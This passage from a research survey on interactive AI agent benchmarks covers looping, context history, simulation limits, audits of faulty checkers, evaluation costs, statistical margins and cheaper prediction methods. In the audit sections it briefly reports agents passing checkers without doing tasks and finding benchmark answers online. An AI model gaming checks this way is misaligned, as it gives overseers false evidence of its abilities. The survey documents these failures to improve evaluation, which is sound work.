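In logs from OSWorld, a test of computer use, agents appear to fail more often in runs that contain loops. UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate computers, had an AUV of 5.3 in those runs and 26.3 in the others. Loops may not have caused all of this difference, because hard tasks make both loops and low scores more likely. About half of the looping actions were clicks, so some agents may have known what to do but kept missing the button.

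The measure also overlooks repetition with small changes. In the text environments, *TIDE* treats two states as the same only if their descriptions match exactly. Opus 4.6 kept trying to balance the same cube in BuilderBench, but each attempt could leave it in a slightly different place, in which case exact matching would not detect a loop. For screenshots, *TIDE* requires a similarity of 0.999. This threshold might miss a change as small as a ticked box and count progress as repetition.

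The value of the history depended on what the agent could see. In the household chores, no model had an AUV above about 1 without the history, because the current observation doesn't tell the agent what it found in other rooms. On the frozen lake, where the whole map is in view, the history lowered the scores of seven of the 17 models, but only two lost more than 2.2 points. With 100 tasks, some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, so the evidence that history often does harm is weaker than *TIDE* suggests.

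Most of the benefit came from the five most recent turns. When four small models (four to nine billion parameters) summarised their history instead, AUV fell in 19 of 20 comparisons. *TIDE* takes this as a sign that memory remains a burden even when summarised, but the drop could equally mean that models of this size write poor summaries.

More information about the environment can also hurt an agent's performance. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents instructions that left out something important, such as that a table was too heavy for one agent to move. Agents normally had to explore to find out what was there, but in one experiment they received a complete description of the environment. With the description, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56.4% to 84.0% on tasks that required finding a tool, but fell from 65.4% to 42.5% on tasks where it had to realise that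 it needed a partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model overlooked the table's weight among irrelevant details. If so, an agent that explores everything may also need to get better at ignoring most of what it finds.

### What simulated and text worlds leave out

In a text game, the command "open the box" either works or doesn't, but a robot has to find the lid, grip it and adjust its force as the lid moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text worlds leave out this continuous control and sensory feedback. BuilderBench has realistic physics, but it gives the agent exact coordinates and a ready-made routine for picking up cubes. This helps researchers test reasoning separately from dexterity, although controlling a real arm may take more knowledge than succeeding in such a world.

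These worlds also pause while the agent thinks. In one episode of the T-block, Opus wrote over 40,000 tokens, but the episode's clock counted only simulated seconds. A real tower could have fallen over in that time. Most of these worlds also don't change on their own, so what the agent has learned about them stays true.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid game in which the agent sees only nearby cells, sometimes wrongly, and must spend energy to see more. Moves can fail, hazards spread, and the rules change during the game. Of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best on the smallest grid won 50% of its games and the best on the largest won 38%. The leading model changed with grid size, but each figure comes from only 50 games, so the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

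Mistakes do little lasting harm in most simulations. BuilderBench resets the cubes for the next episode, Task2Quiz restores the whole world for the next task, and the Minecraft team could die 605 times and still win. Under those conditions, trying things to see what happens is a good strategy. But in the stock-keeping program, an agent that pressed "delete" to see what it did might erase the only record of a delivery. BuilderBench and Task2Quiz don't deduct points for reckless experiments, so their scores can't be used to tell whether an agent explores carefully or avoids lasting damage only because the world is reset.

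## What interactive evaluations cost and where audits found errors

The developers of a benchmark usually check its tasks and scoring themselves. In 2025, two groups examined several interactive benchmarks, most of them built by other people. One group looked for faults in the tasks and scoring rules. The other ran many models and harnesses through the same software and searched the logs. The models they tested are out of date, but audits in 2026 found similar faults in newer benchmarks.

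### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that a benchmark must meet for its scores to be evidence of an ability. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent completed the task.

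Suppose an agent must produce the quarterly report from the stock-keeping program, whose export drops rows without a date. If every row in that quarter has a date, an agent that never noticed the fault still gets the report right, so the test lacks task validity. If the checker only confirms that a report exists, wrong figures pass and the test lacks outcome validity. For a memory test, task validity requires that success depend on something the agent remembered. MemoryArena's search tasks don't meet this requirement, because the last step repeats the whole question.

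Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its items include whether the harness removes everything left over from the previous task, whether a reference program can solve each task, and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table shows by how many percentage points some of the faults could change a score.

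| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38 too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | 31 too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model grader | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low |

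In τ-bench, the agent serves customers and should refuse some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark grades these tasks by checking that the database is unchanged, so an empty reply passes. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set, so an agent that only gave empty replies would score 38%, more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o had scored. Published scores were probably too high by less than 38 points, because a competent agent that refuses these requests deserves the credit.

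The OSWorld figure is also close to a maximum. Changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so an agent lost 28 percentage points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. The KernelBench figure is more reliable because it comes from re-examining code that a model had written.

Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped build. For one kind of attack, the checker looked for a certain command in the database log without confirming that the database had executed it. This error had raised scores by 32.5 points. The team found a second fault because agents kept succeeding at one attack in trial runs, which suggested that something other than skill explained their success.

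### What 21,730 runs cost and what the logs revealed

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, or about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run. Their software spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

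Testing a model cost about $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents use real websites. The team left out Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 to test on Online Mind2Web and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

The team also used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Agents often recover from such errors, so not every obstacle caused the failure, but some scores must be too low because of faults in the test environment.

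Other scores were too high because some agents passed the checker without doing the task, and in eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online. The most expensive problem was a ready-made τ-bench agent whose prompt included worked examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they discarded.

A single score can also hide how serious a failure is. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or books a flight with the wrong credit card, though the stock-keeping company would regard these failures very differently.

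### The audits of 2026

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to read the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for agentic and tool-use benchmarks, compared with 13.2% for mathematics and 41.5% for medicine.

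These are unconfirmed reports from one model, and the agent ran none of the tasks. To test how accurate such an auditor is, Wang and colleagues compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had proposed independently. In this test, the auditor could also read logs of earlier attempts. It found 14 of 21 known faults, and 58% of its findings matched one of them. Some of the unmatched findings were real faults the maintainers had missed. If 60% of the reports on agentic benchmarks were correct, about one task in eight would have a major fault.

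Removing the suspect tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of some models. Part of this rise could have come from removing hard tasks that the auditor mistook for broken ones.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmarks' official checkers by running them on altered versions of correct solutions. Some versions had a step removed or a value changed, and the checker should fail them. For some benchmarks, other versions had only harmless changes, and the checker should pass them.

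| Benchmark | Tasks | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a solution with a small error, and 24 more can't tell a correct database from an untouched one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a repair with one part missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 get a different verdict when the same answer is graded twice |
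| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a damaged result |

τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench, and it still has the fault that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025. On 23 airline tasks, an agent that does nothing gets full marks. MCP-Atlas relies on a model grader, and its verdicts changed even at the setting that should make its output as repeatable as possible.

The count of six faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench looks low partly because the team could test only 33 of the 66 tasks. The faulty tasks make up 18% of those tested. For the other 33, the reference solution failed or produced no verdict on the team's machines, or the environment would not start.

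Most of the faults made checkers too lenient, but we can't tell from this how much agents benefited. Zhang and colleagues made the flawed solutions themselves, and real agents may seldom make the same mistakes. Altered solutions can also still be correct. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of them, and the team checked these by hand and judged that 34 still met every requirement.

Finding failures that weren't the agent's fault requires a different method. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has people and language models judge whether the agent, the checker or the task was to blame in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. An audit of failed runs can't find undeserved successes, so a benchmark needs a separate audit for those.

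One thorough review before release is not enough either. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of the tasks. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the resulting SWE-bench Verified still accepted wrong repairs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from this history and adds that contamination can build up after the review.

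### Why interactive tests cost more

A static question usually takes one call to the model, while an agent may need dozens of calls for a task. The harness normally sends the history again with each call, so the amount of text grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds d tokens, then over n steps the model reads a total of

d · n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps produces a log of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million in total because it rereads the log at every step. In a run of 100 steps, it reads 10.1 million, about four times as many. Compaction and discounts for repeated text make the cost rise more slowly than this.

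Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the cost of testing three models once in the same harness, OpenHands, as of June 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |
| GAIA | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |

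The number of tasks is a poor guide to an evaluation's cost. For Claude 5, a Commit0 task cost about $12.50 and a SWE-bench Verified task about $1.40. Longer professional tasks cost even more. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 once through the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents at about $10,900. A full ARC-AGI-3 test has cost up to $50,000. Repeating a test costs the same amount again, as does testing each change to the agent.

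Interactive evaluations cost more than the model fees. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their common software, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. Benchmarks also needed upkeep. When an OpenAI update removed one option from two models, several harnesses broke. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some companies replace a model with a different version under the same name, so a later run may not test the same model. A human baseline adds wages, and people may need hours for a task that takes an agent minutes.

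### How much a score can vary by chance

High costs lead researchers to use few tasks and few runs. Suppose an agent passes 25 of 50 independent tasks. With p as the success rate and n as the number of tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.139

The agent's measured success rate is therefore 50%, give or take 14 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

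Current benchmarks are often about this size. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives six recent agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one scored attempt at each of 75 tasks, so a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. Quality checks can shrink a benchmark further. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a new version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The team started with 30 tasks and had 19 left after reading the logs and removing faulty ones. The top five of 12 agents had statistically indistinguishable scores, which the paper takes as a sign that the new tasks are saturated too. But with only 19 tasks, each is worth more than five points, and agents of noticeably different ability could easily be indistinguishable.

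Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise because a hard task counts against both, but detecting a small difference still takes many tasks. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points on 552 tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.9. On 50 similar tasks, the interval would be about 12 points either way, so the same lead could not be distinguished from zero.

All of this assumes that tasks are independent, which is rarely true when an agent carries its memory from one task to the next. One misleading note can spoil ten later tasks, and one good note can rescue them. If each stream has m tasks and r is the average correlation between results in the same stream, the margin grows by a factor of

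√(1 + (m − 1)r)

For 50 tasks in ten streams of five, with r = 0.3, the factor is √2.2, which raises the margin from 14 points to almost 21. For a single stream of 50 tasks, a correlation of only 0.1 would raise it to about 34 points. Researchers can't estimate r from a single run of one stream, so they have to restart the agent with an empty memory several times, preferably on different tasks. Repeating the same tasks shows only how much the agent varies between runs. In Vending-Bench, for example, the same model made a profit in one run and sold nothing in another.

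A larger sample doesn't correct a faulty checker. If the checker accepts a share f of wrong results and rejects a share g of right ones, an agent with a true success rate p will score

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

If a checker passes 10% of failed attempts (f) and rejects 5% of successful ones (g), agents that actually succeed 40% and 60% of the time score 44% and 61%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. The ranking can reverse if the weaker agent makes more of the mistakes that the checker misses.

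### Running fewer tasks

Many agents have already taken the best-known benchmarks, and their results show which tasks are most informative. The usual approach, item response theory, gives each task a difficulty b and a value a for how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones. The chance that an agent with ability u passes is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − b)))

Researchers estimate a and b from the earlier agents. They then estimate u from a new agent's results on a few tasks and use it to predict the agent's score on the rest.

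Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, added information from the logs. A language model summarises how each agent approached a task, and the method places the new agent near earlier ones that worked similarly. They tested it on 107 agents with results on SWE-bench Verified, each time leaving out every agent based on the same model family as the one they were predicting. The table shows the average error in percentage points when the tasks were chosen at random.

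| Method | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score on those tasks | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Item response theory | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Item response theory and logs | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Predicting the average score of the earlier agents, without running any task, gave an error of 13.9 points. Using one task and its log reduced the error to 8.1 points, a large improvement for a single task but still more than the gap between many competing models. The logs added little once there were 20 tasks, and they helped less on Terminal-Bench 2 however many tasks were used. Choosing each task based on the results so far worked better than choosing at random, with an error of 3.4 points after 20 tasks.

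Choosing tasks by price is riskier. *ParEvalLayer* (2026), which examines when a partial evaluation is enough to compare two agents, warns that running the cheapest tasks first may cover only a narrow part of the benchmark. Even a large lead after 25 tasks may not be enough evidence that one agent is better.

Other methods replace the agent's work with something cheaper. *PACE* (2026) predicts agent scores from a pool of inexpensive tests, and describes a benchmark that turns agents' logs into multiple-choice questions. These methods have the same problem as static tests, because the agent doesn't have to act. They can work only if quiz scores and agent scores stay correlated, and Hou and colleagues found a moderate correlation among the 20 models they tested.

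### When the predictions fail

Any method that learns from earlier agents may fail on an agent that behaves differently. Guo and colleagues tested this on APEX-Agents by leaving all seven Qwen models out of the training data and predicting their scores from 40 of the 480 tasks. They compared their method, DualViewEval, which uses both logs and results, with two methods that use only results. The table gives the prediction errors in points.

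| Method | Average, ordinary test | Average, unseen Qwen models | Worst Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseEval | 5.6 | 5.9 | 11.1 |
| EssenceBench | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| DualViewEval | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The average errors hardly rose, and two of them fell, but there were failures on individual models. SparseEval's estimate for Qwen3.7-Plus was off by 11.1 points, when the model's real score was 24.3%, and a developer could not have detected this from the average error. DualViewEval's worst error was 4.5 points, on a model that scored 18.9%.

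This was also a fairly easy test of prediction on new models, because the Qwen models scored between 13% and 32%, well within the other models' range of 2% to 52%. Scores would be harder to predict for a model that beats all earlier ones, which is the kind people most want to evaluate. Guo and colleagues cite Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that such predictions can get worse when a model differs substantially from earlier ones.

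Shi and colleagues instead save money within each task with EarlyEval, a method that stops a run once its outcome seems clear. In one published OpenHands run of 45 steps, for example, the agent made the correct change at step 23 and used the remaining steps to test it. Two small statistical models, trained on other agents' logs, estimate the chances of success and failure after every step. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly for 95% of those, and saved 26% of all steps. It saved a larger share of input tokens, 33%, because later steps resend a longer history. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average.

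The predictor did worse with an unfamiliar harness than with an unfamiliar model. On Terminal-Bench, at the same confidence threshold, it saved 25% of the steps when the model was new but only 7% when the harness was. Shi and colleagues explain that the predictions depend on the rhythm of a run, which the harness sets. Some strong agents also lost more than average. In the test with unfamiliar models, OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points, while the average loss was 2.0. An agent that often recovers from a bad start will lose points if the predictor was trained on agents that don't.

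Leaving out tasks and stopping runs early both work poorly for tests of learning. In a task stream, the agent's state depends on everything it did before, so leaving out tasks changes how well prepared it is for the rest. Stopping a run early prevents the agent from learning from the last steps, including whether its solution worked. Researchers could safely leave out whole streams, or stop early on held-out tests, where the agent's memory is frozen. EvoPathBench would benefit from stopping held-out tests early, because running and testing its agents used far more tokens than updating their memories.
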